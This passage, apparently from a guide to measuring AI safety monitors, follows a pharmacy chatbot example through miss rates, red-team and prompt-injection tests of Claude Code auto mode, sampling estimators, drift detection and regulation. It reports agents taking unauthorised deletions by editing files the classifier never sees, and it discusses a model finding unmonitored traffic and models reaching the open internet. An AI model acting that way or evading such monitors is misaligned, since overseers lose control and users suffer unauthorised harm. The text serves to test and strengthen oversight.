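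Yang and colleagues tested 22 models as judges. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). Requiring a judge to quote evidence for its verdict reduced misses on plain safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. The requirement helped little with sycophancy, where no single sentence may show that the hint affected the answer.

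They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on different parts of a collection of about 154,000 examples to test whether learning some kinds of violation would help it catch others. Training on insecure code reduced the model's miss rate for insecure code from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but the same model missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophancy examples made it catch nearly all violations, but it also wrongly flagged 64% to 93% of acceptable answers. Training on the whole collection raised the miss rate for specification gaming from 49% to 70%.

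A buyer who saw only the insecure-code result would think the monitor was almost perfect. The pharmacy could run the same kind of check by leaving all the Clause 3 examples out of training and measuring how many false reassurances the detector catches. The result would give some idea of how the detector will handle a kind of bad advice that nobody has thought of yet.

The miss rates in *AutoMonitor-Bench* shouldn't be read as rates for real traffic. Half of its cases are violations, and its specification gaming examples include only those that two experts both considered clear, which leaves out disputed cases that are probably harder. By contrast, some of the plain safety cases may be mislabeled, because some labels come from people's preferences between two answers, and the less popular answer isn't always a violation.

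### Attacking the monitor

An attacker, unlike a customer who happens to write in Polish, looks for whatever the monitor handles worst. Testing with published attacks is a start, but relying on it alone can lead developers to greatly overestimate how well a monitor resists an attacker. When Kramár and colleagues applied a list of known jailbreaks to forbidden requests, their chosen probe missed 2.4% of them. It missed 42% when a language model disguised the requests in new ways.

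Expert red-teamers go further because they study the monitor's responses and adapt, but this takes time. Against the first system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, red-teamers found four attacks that obtained detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. They estimated that these attacks took an average of 27 hours each. A test that gave each person one day could easily have missed all four.

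The same study shows how little can be concluded from a few successes. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives an interval for the rate of serious vulnerabilities in the first and last systems.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand | 95% interval per thousand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
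| Last | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals mostly overlap, but two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it's better to compare them directly. The last system received 22% of the attempts. If both systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of being found in the last system, which would have had one or none about 15% of the time. The last system therefore looks less vulnerable, but chance could reasonably explain the difference. One person's attempts build on each other, so they aren't independent, and the real uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests.

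An interval of this kind also describes only the attackers who took part. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage cascade after participants in the bounty program had found none. A finding of "no successful attack" should therefore come with the number of testers, their experience, the hours they spent, what they knew about the monitor and what they stood to earn. Even with these details, the finding can't be used to estimate the success rate of future attacks, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. Once someone publishes a method that works, others can use it immediately.

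### Two outside attacks on auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced permission requests with auto mode by default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Two of the tests it describes involved attacks by outside organisations.

In the first, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded and suggested ways to fix the weaknesses. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested the classifier on separate attacks that Anthropic never received.

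This is a good design, because a developer can always block the specific attacks it has been shown. On the separate set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old one missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch about 60 of those but miss about 18 that the old one had caught, for a total of about 78 misses. Apollo found the new misses only because it reran the attacks that the old version had caught.

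Anthropic's headline figure, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, combines the separate set with the set it had used to improve the classifier. Reporting the separate set alone would have been more informative. The result is still evidence that the changes worked on new attacks, at least on those written by the same team. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks there were, whether false alarms increased or whether it paid Apollo.

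For the second test, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try prompt injections. The company prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times against each model. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would support an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate of attacks of this kind. But ten runs of one scenario will often end the same way. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 independent cases, and the limit would rise to about 4%.

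The test also shows very little about what auto mode contributed. When Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks on Claude models without it, an average of 0.09% succeeded, or two in 2,160 attempts, so the monitor had little room to improve the result. The same test can measure more when the unguarded model is more vulnerable. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, switching on OpenAI's own automatic reviewer cut successful attacks from 19.0% (137 of 720) to 5.8% (42 of 720). Anthropic points out that OpenAI had since released a new version of that reviewer.

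Trajectory Labs had developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, instead of adapting them to auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the researcher Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode on 26 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and that it worked in three or four of every five runs. Rehberger noted that his samples were tiny, but a few runs are enough to show that a working attack exists.

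### Comparing a monitor with what it replaces

A monitor with an 11% miss rate may be much better or worse than what it replaces. Auto mode mostly replaces people who approve commands one at a time, so Anthropic measured how well people do this. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, telling them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

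The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, judging the same commands, stopped 937, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both judged the same commands, so the ones on which they disagreed are the most informative. Auto mode was right and the tester wrong 800 times, and the reverse happened six times. Chance can't explain a difference of that size. People also got worse during a session. Their stopping rate fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline is some of the best evidence for the fatigue that could affect the pharmacy's reviewers.

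The 13.6% is less certain to apply elsewhere. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Somebody guarding her own company's database might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated in some way, which could have made them more careful than usual.

The study also didn't measure false alarms, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% comes from an earlier test, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. A fuller study would also have planted harmless commands that look dangerous and counted how many each side blocked.

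Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having them check whatever it allowed would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the severity. This comparison is weaker evidence than the study with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work.

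The two percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with 1,000 flagged under manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. The percentages would then mean 63 serious cases under manual approval and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Without the number of sessions in each mode and the share flagged, the comparison can't show which mode causes more harm.

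### An outside test with an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a far worse result for auto mode four months before Anthropic's announcement. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. They varied how vague each request was, how many items it seemed to cover and how much was at stake. For example, one user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" in an environment that also contains similarly named jobs the agent must leave alone.

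A fixed rule determined which items each request authorised. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus judged each action against the rule, and a person who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44.

| | Reached the classifier | Skipped it as file edits inside the project | All actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised actions | 91 | 51 | 142 |
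| Of these, allowed | 64 (70.3%) | 51 (100%) | 115 (81.0%) |
| Authorised actions | 69 | 42 | 111 |
| Of these, blocked | 22 (31.9%) | 0 | 22 (19.8%) |

Part of the gap between 17% and 81% is because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. In this test, some of those files contained lists of jobs or of stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the list instead. The agent wasn't trying to avoid the monitor, but 51 unauthorised changes went through unchecked.

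The exemption alone could raise the miss rate from 17% to 47%. If the classifier had missed only 17% of the 91 unauthorised actions it received, it would have let through about 15. Adding the 51 it never received makes 66 of 142, or 47%. The classifier's poorer performance on these tasks accounts for the rise from there to 81%.

Ji and colleagues deliberately made their tasks harder by putting permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work in which somebody had noticed a problem. The classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, so when jobs have similar names, it often can't tell who owns them. Acceptable actions were hard to classify for the same reason, which helps to explain why the classifier blocked 32% of those it checked, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's sample of normal traffic. Ji and colleagues say that their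 figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's and shouldn't be applied to normal traffic.

The 81% miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Removing stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Across the other three tasks, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions, or 64%. The effect of the exemption depends on how often real projects contain files that control something important, which is an open question.

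One of the paper's secondary findings deserves more caution than it gets. The miss rate was 94% (95% interval 83% to 100%) when the request named a single target and 78% (66% to 89%) when it covered many. The researchers state that these intervals don't overlap, but they do, from 83% to 89%. They also warn that the different jobs contributed unequally to the two groups.

Ji and colleagues used a different baseline from Anthropic's, running the same requests with no permission check. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without the check and 42 with auto mode. With one run per request, a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. The measure counts only finished tasks as successes, so it leaves out cases where auto mode prevented harm but the agent didn't finish the task. This baseline is relevant to many users, since Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions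 start with permission checks turned off.

The figures describe auto mode as it was in April 2026. In August, Anthropic announced changes that give the classifier some of the information it lacked, including the state of a repository before a command that could discard work. Rerunning the 128 requests on the new version would show how much this helped, and the whole original run cost only about $16.

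Outsiders can't always test a product this easily. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for AI agents, had to test auto mode from inside Claude Code because Anthropic doesn't offer it separately. The researchers could record a verdict only if the agent proposed the action they wanted to test. Sometimes it didn't, so they scored auto mode on fewer cases than its rivals. If the agent declined to propose unusually risky actions, the comparison would be uneven.

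A test can also define violations too narrowly. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One deployed a project but also overwrote part of its source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three of its tables. A test that checked only whether the user had authorised the command would have marked both verdicts as correct. Two cases can't establish a miss rate, and they come from researchers presenting a rival method, which runs a command in isolation first and reports its effects.

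## Checking the monitor while it is in use

Once the monitor is running, the pharmacy learns far more about false alarms than about misses. Reviewers find the false alarms among the 1,090 answers the monitor flags each day, but nobody reads the other 998,910, so the pharmacy usually learns of a miss only if a customer complains. If the monitor loses much of its recall, it can even seem to have improved, because it may flag fewer answers and so raise fewer false alarms.

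### Running the monitor without acting on it

Before the monitor blocks anything, the pharmacy can run it on real traffic in shadow deployment, as Anthropic did with the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. This measures the flag rate and the time each check takes. If the pharmacists read the flagged answers, they also learn the precision, but not the miss rate. A detector that caught no attacks could have had the same 0.05% flag rate as Anthropic's system.

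Shadow deployment is good at exposing false alarms that would recur every day. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent that writes regular reports. The monitor looks for cases where the agent has turned an internal error into fluent but false text, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on captured error pages. On the monitor's first run, a rule against repeated filler text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. Wu corrected the rule the same day, and the monitor then raised no flags in 26 days of shadow deployment.

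During a shadow deployment, the monitor blocks nothing, so customers still receive any bad advice. Attackers also have no reason to change their wording until the monitor starts blocking, so the traffic may become harder to judge after that.

### Estimating misses from a sample

To estimate how many violations the monitor misses, somebody has to read unflagged answers. Suppose the pharmacists read a random 10,000 of them and find no violations. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.03% of all the unflagged answers, or about 300, could still be violations. The monitor caught 90, so its recall could be as low as 90 / 390, or 23%.

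The monitor in this example actually misses only ten violations a day, so about 90% of the time a sample of 10,000 answers would contain none of them, and the pharmacists would get this weak result after 500 hours of reading at three minutes per answer. Spreading the 10,000 answers over a month wouldn't help, because the number of possible misses would grow along with the number of violations caught. To support a claim of at least 80% recall, the pharmacists would have to read about 122,000 of one day's answers without finding a miss.

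Reviewers can do better by dividing the unflagged answers into bands by score and reading a larger share of the band just below the threshold of 0.80, where most of a useful detector's misses should fall.

| Score | Unflagged answers | Answers read | Weight | Violations found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 90,000 | 6,000 | 15 | 0 |
| Below 0.20 | 898,910 | 1,500 | About 599 | 0 |

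Each violation they find has to stand for the unread answers in its band as well:

estimated misses = sum over bands of (answers in band / answers read) × violations found

Here the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8 misses, which gives a recall of 90 / 98, or 92%. This method is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If eight of the ten real misses are in the top band and two are in the middle one, its standard error is about 7 misses, compared with 31 for a simple random sample of the same size.

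The lowest band remains a problem, because finding no violations in 1,500 answers still allows for about 1,800 misses there. The pharmacists need other evidence that violations rarely score so low. Suppose they have 181 labelled violations from their earlier test, and none scored below 0.20. If real violations resemble those, at most about 1.7% of them score that low. With the upper limits of 25 and 45 misses for the other two bands, this gives at most about 73 misses in total and a recall of at least 55%. (Each of the three limits has 95% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence.) That is much better than 23%, but it depends on real violations resembling the test ones, and an attacker who disguises a request may get a very low score.

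Labelling errors can also make the recall estimate far too low. If the pharmacists wrongly mark one acceptable answer in 1,000 as a violation, a simple sample of 10,000 will contain about ten false misses. Each one counts for about 100 answers, so the estimate would be 1,000 misses and a recall of 8%. A second pharmacist should check every answer marked as a violation.

The estimator also requires every answer to have some chance of selection. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's account of how it monitors AI use inside the company. One monitor reads a 25% sample of the potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools. Monitoring covers only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use and excludes some non-coding uses. If an agent took 100 harmful actions in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, the sample would have only about an 18% chance of including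 at least one. thezvi objects that a capable model could work out which activity goes unchecked, and proposes giving every output a small random chance of being checked. The pharmacy needs the same rule for a statistical reason, because its sample provides no information about traffic it can never include.

Anthropic's staff read about 50 trajectories a week, after a second stage filters the first monitors' flags. This stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the correct flags. A team that uses such a filter should also check a sample of the flags it discards.

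### Comparing the monitor's finds with other reports

Complaints offer a cheaper way to estimate the misses. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, capture–recapture, can combine the monitor's finds with violations that customers and staff report independently:

estimated total = monitor's finds × reported violations / violations found by both

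Suppose the monitor finds 90 violations in a shadow deployment, customers report 20, and 18 of those are among the monitor's 90. The estimated total is 90 × 20 / 18 = 100, so the monitor's estimated recall is 90%. This method works only if flagged answers reach customers, because customers can't report answers the monitor has blocked, and the two sets of violations would then no longer overlap.

The method also assumes that a violation the monitor catches is no more likely than any other to draw a complaint. If both sources find only obvious violations, the estimated total can be far too low. There might be 100 obvious violations and 200 subtle ones, such as a slightly excessive dose. If the monitor catches 90 of the obvious ones and customers report 20 of them, the overlap could again be 18 and the estimate 100. The real total would be 300, and the monitor's recall only 30%. OpenAI's internal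 monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, so this formula would put its recall at 100%.

Asking customers for feedback may not fix this. A participant in NIST's workshops, quoted by Rao and colleagues, expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A customer who is confidently told the wrong dose may be happy with the answer and so ignore the survey.

### Twelve days without a flag

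Wu's monitor is an extreme case because it found nothing once it was in use. It has two layers. The first is a set of five fixed rules, each based on a past failure, that check a finished report for signs such as an error code. If a rule matches, the second layer, a model judge, reads the report and has to quote evidence from it word for word. The system discards any quotation it can't find in the report.

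People who have built a monitor usually want to see it in use, so Wu wrote down the conditions for switching it on before looking at the shadow data. The monitor had to have no recurring false alarms left to fix, cost almost nothing on quiet days, and have either found a real failure or raised no flags at all. It met the last condition by raising no flags, so it went into service without having caught a failure. The conditions protected users from false alarms but required no evidence of recall in live use.

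Wu also set the analysis rules in advance, including a commitment to publish a negative result. According to the paper's abstract, Wu did this before the live period began, but according to the detailed account, it was on 31 July 2026, five days after the first live day but still before anyone had read the data.

The monitor raised no flags on the 12 days that counted, so its precision would be 0 / 0. Wu reports it as undefined rather than 100%, even though the monitor raised no false alarms.

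How much silence reveals depends on how many flags a working monitor would have raised. If it would raise λ flags on average over some period, and these occur independently, the chance of none is

P(no flags) = e^(−λ)

The pharmacy expects 1,090 flags a day, so a day with none would mean something had broken. A working monitor that should fire once every ten days on average would still go 12 days without firing about 30% of the time (e^(−1.2)). Wu had no expected rate and concedes that the live data cannot show whether the monitor had nothing to catch or was unable to catch it.

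The offline tests help only a little. The fixed rules caught all six known failures they were designed for, wrongly flagged none of four sound reports, and caught none of four new kinds of failure. With only four cases in each of the last two groups, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 53%, and so could the recall on new kinds of failure. Of 24 past incidents, 16 left no text for the monitor to read, for example because a process died without a message.

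A postscript shows that the monitor did miss failures during the later period without flags. On 18 August, a person reading a routine report noticed that the agent had invented a credibility label for one source and rated a social-media source too highly. None of the monitor's rules could detect either mistake. Wu had decided in advance to count any failure that a person found first as a miss. By 5 October, the monitor had run for another 56 days without raising a flag. Wu added a rule for these labels, which caught both mistakes when run on the same report.

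### Eleven months with the classifiers off

A monitor can also raise no flags because it is not running. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, based on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing reached a reviewer, and a dashboard of flags would have shown no problem on these platforms.

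After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent on the platforms during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. This is fairly reassuring, but the model has a miss rate too, and estimating it would require reading some of the transcripts it didn't mark. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it now thought it more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered.

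Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related precaution, new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. A simpler check is to compare the number of answers the chatbot sends with the number the monitor scores. If the chatbot sends a million answers and the monitor scores 940,000, then 60,000 have bypassed it.

For a more thorough check, the pharmacy can plant known violations every day in each route by which answers reach customers, marked so that no customer receives them. It can then check that each one produces a flag and the right response. One planted question a day on each contractor platform could have exposed Anthropic's gap almost immediately.

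Planted tests can detect a partial failure too. With 20 planted violations a day and a normal recall of 90%, the monitor will usually catch about 18. If the pharmacy investigates whenever the monitor catches 14 or fewer, it will have a false alarm on about 1% of days. If recall fell to 60%, the pharmacy would have an 87% chance of investigating on the first day. The result applies only to the kinds of violation the pharmacists thought to plant, so they should keep adding new ones, including any that sampling shows the monitor missed.

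The tests have to cover the whole system, since the detector may work while something around it doesn't. Wu lists ten silent failures of the monitor itself, none of which ordinary operation alone revealed. In one, the program that started the monitor never loaded the file containing its on/off setting, so switching the monitor on would have left it in shadow mode. Wu found this by checking the connection before using it. On the first live day, the software added the monitor's verdicts after it had prepared the prompt for scoring, so they had no effect on the scores, although reports indicated that they did.

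Wu also disables each rule in turn and confirms that the failure the rule was written to catch gets through. If the test still passes with the rule disabled, it isn't testing the rule. In the same system, an alert for a complete loss of the language model searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written, but its test had passed because the test itself supplied the phrase.

### Repeating tests and detecting drift

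The pharmacy should also keep a fixed set of labelled answers and rerun it after every change to the policy, the monitor or the chatbot. When the policy changes, the answers may need new labels before the rerun. When the chatbot changes, the developers need to put the same questions to the new version and label its answers, because the old answers can't show how the monitor handles the new chatbot's style. As in the tests before deployment, the set should include cases the monitor already catches, and the developers should hold part of it back from tuning.

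Unannounced changes are harder to notice. Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the monitor's operating conditions, and it can affect the scores in different ways.

| What changes | Example at the pharmacy | Effect on scores | How to find it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Winter brings more questions about children's fever | More answers score in the middle and upper ranges | Compare flag rates and scores with earlier weeks |
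| The chatbot | The supplier updates it without notice | A sudden shift, even for identical questions | Send the same questions every day |
| The world | A manufacturer lowers a dose limit | Possibly none | Have pharmacists label recent answers |

A control chart is enough to show a sudden change in the flag rate. If flags occur independently and average 1,090 a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 33, the square root of the average. A count above about 1,190 is more than three standard deviations above the average. Real traffic varies more than this between weekdays and weekends, so the pharmacy should base the chart's limits on its own records.

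A small lasting rise needs a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up the excess from day to day:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the day's number of flags, μ is the usual average and k is an allowance for noise. If k is half a standard deviation and the alarm goes off when S exceeds five standard deviations, the sum takes about 10 days on average to detect a lasting rise of 33 flags a day, compared with about 44 for the control chart. A second sum can detect falls, which matter more if the detector is losing recall.

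The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares all the scores from two periods. For each score, it compares the share of answers at or below that score in the two periods, then takes the largest difference. With a million answers in each period, a difference of about 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant at the 5% level, even if it has no practical importance. Yet the test could fail to detect a doubling of the flag rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, because this might change those shares by only 0.1 percentage points. The pharmacy therefore needs to watch the flag rate separately.

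None of these tests would detect the new dose limit. "Up to 6 tablets" gets the same score as before, although it is now bad advice. The pharmacists have to label fresh answers and compare the share of errors with the previous month's, using Fisher's exact test if the counts are small. This is the kind of drift an organisation is most likely to overlook, because fresh labels are often late or missing.

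### Stored conversations and what to do after an alert

Almost all of these checks require the pharmacy to keep conversations that reveal its customers' illnesses and medicines. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how they could review logs without invading users' privacy. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of what somebody did can still identify them, according to research in the NIST report. Summaries across many users protect privacy better but remove the detail a pharmacist needs to judge a single answer.

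The drawback of deleting conversations early is that no one can search them later. Anthropic could search for misuse after its eleven-month gap only because it still had the transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that, in a separate investigation, Anthropic searched old records and found models that had reached the open internet. The pharmacy could keep scores and verdicts for years but full conversations for only a few months, with a small random sample kept longer under stricter access. It then could not recheck most older answers when it discovered a new kind of violation.

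Participants described unmeasured uncertainty and a lack of plans for anomalies. One was still unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Rao and colleagues record a call for "deviation thresholds", limits that trigger a review or correction when performance moves too far from its baseline.

The pharmacy can set such limits in advance. For example, if the monitor catches 14 or fewer of the day's 20 planted violations, the engineer on duty could restrict the chatbot to questions about stock and prices until somebody finds the cause. If sampling uncovers a dangerous dose, a named pharmacist should contact the customer that day, which is possible only if the pharmacy has kept a way to reach her. The pharmacy can also record the monitor's recall as "92%, possibly as low as 55%" instead of 92%.

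## What laws and regulators require of output monitoring

The pharmacy chain set its own limits, but some operators must also satisfy a regulator. Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot, which people talk to for friendship and comfort, in Berlin, Los Angeles, New York and Shanghai, and a user writes "nobody would notice if I was gone". California and New York require the company to have a protocol for suicidal messages that refers the user to a crisis line. The EU's AI Act has no such rule. China regulates companion chatbots directly and has a national standard that sets numerical pass rates for model outputs.

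Together, these texts require operators to keep logs, track performance, prevent certain outputs, report incidents and prove that their safeguards work. The requirement to prove that safeguards work is the least developed. An operator could meet the logging and reporting requirements even if its monitor missed most violations.

### Logs and performance in the European Union

Most of the AI Act's monitoring duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's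 instructions and report risks to the provider. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an error rate. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it. This declaration covers the whole system, so a provider could state how accurately its hiring tool ranks applicants and publish nothing about the component that checks the tool's written explanations for discriminatory remarks.

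The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys. It left the wording of Articles 12, 14, 15, 26 and 73 unchanged. A system already on the market by the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

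Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, and the postponement doesn't name them. They should still have little practical effect until it ends, because it covers the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires. If it publishes the template on that date, providers of hiring tools will have three months to use it before the high-risk rules apply to them.

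A text-only companion chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses, but improving its monitor could change that. If the chatbot also took voice calls and the company added a detector that infers despair from the user's tone of voice, the high-risk duties would probably apply, because the list includes emotion recognition from biometric data. A detector that reads only a transcript would not trigger them. Selling the chatbot inside a doll could also make it high-risk. The amended Act treats an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a safety component of a toy is high-risk if the toy needs an outside assessment.

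Article 55 applies instead to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and test their models, including with adversarial attacks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show compliance. It lists monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs among the possible safety measures. Under the Code, measures should withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, but it sets no maximum miss rate. If the companion company rents its model, these duties stay with the model's developer.

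Harmonised standards should eventually define words like "appropriate" in terms a company can test. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. The standards are late, and in a recital to the Omnibus, the European Union blames the delay for making compliance more burdensome than expected. Without a standard, each provider has to decide what "appropriate" means and defend that decision to a regulator.

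### Preventing particular outputs

The AI Act will regulate some outputs directly from 2 December 2026, when it begins to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Suppose the companion chatbot can send pictures, and a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version. The company didn't build the chatbot for this purpose, so putting it on the market breaks the ban only if the chatbot produces such images foreseeably and reproducibly, without significant technical modification, and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse.

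Under the ban, any provider whose system could easily produce such images should therefore have safeguards, but these need not include a runtime monitor. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists output controls, runtime prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible measures, along with cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. A provider might not need a monitor if its model had never learned to generate nudity.

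The same recital describes measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. "Demonstrably" suggests that the company will need test results, but the recital sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". If users make 1,000 such requests a day and the safeguards miss 1% of them, ten people a day become victims. The text doesn't settle whether that counts as reliable prevention, and a recital only guides interpretation.

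Testing these safeguards is legally difficult because generating child abuse material is a crime, whereas the pharmacy's pharmacists could write as much bad medical advice as they needed for a test set. Recital 13 allows for red-teaming to check compliance with the ban if national law recognises a defence for it. A company may therefore be able to measure its miss rate in one member state but not in another.

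California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of the protocol. Bots used only for customer service are exempt, so the pharmacy's Clause 4 would be a voluntary rule in California. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal statements.

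If the monitor misses "nobody would notice if I was gone" and the user gets no referral, the company could argue in New York that its efforts were reasonable even though they failed. California's text is harder to interpret. It requires the company to maintain a protocol, which the company did, but the protocol must provide a notice "if the user expresses suicidal ideation", and this time it did not. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under this law, the company would owe at least $1,000 for each miss that injures someone if courts treat every miss as a violation, and nothing if a written protocol is enough.

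In China, Article 14 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. Separate rules on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. Their December 2025 draft would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of suicide. The user in the example wasn't explicit, so even such a strict duty might not have applied to the message.

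### What operators have to report

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Under the Omnibus, providers that the EU's AI Office supervises report to that office instead of a national authority. The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

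A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident doesn't help find the misses nobody notices. If the monitor fails to flag a suicidal message and the user comes to no visible harm, the company has nothing to report. Even if the user dies, the company might never connect the death with the conversation. Incident reports are therefore no better than the pharmacy's complaints for estimating a miss rate.

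Starting on 1 July 2027, California will require every operator of a companion chatbot to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must include the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year and its protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will post data from the reports online.

The number of referrals reveals little about the monitor. Suppose users of two chatbots each send 20,000 suicidal messages in a year.

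| | Suicidal messages caught | False alarms | Referrals reported | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot A | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Chatbot B | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 50% |

Both companies report 20,000 referrals, although B's monitor misses five times as many messages. If B raised its threshold and caught only 5,000, a reader might conclude from the lower count that its users were doing better.

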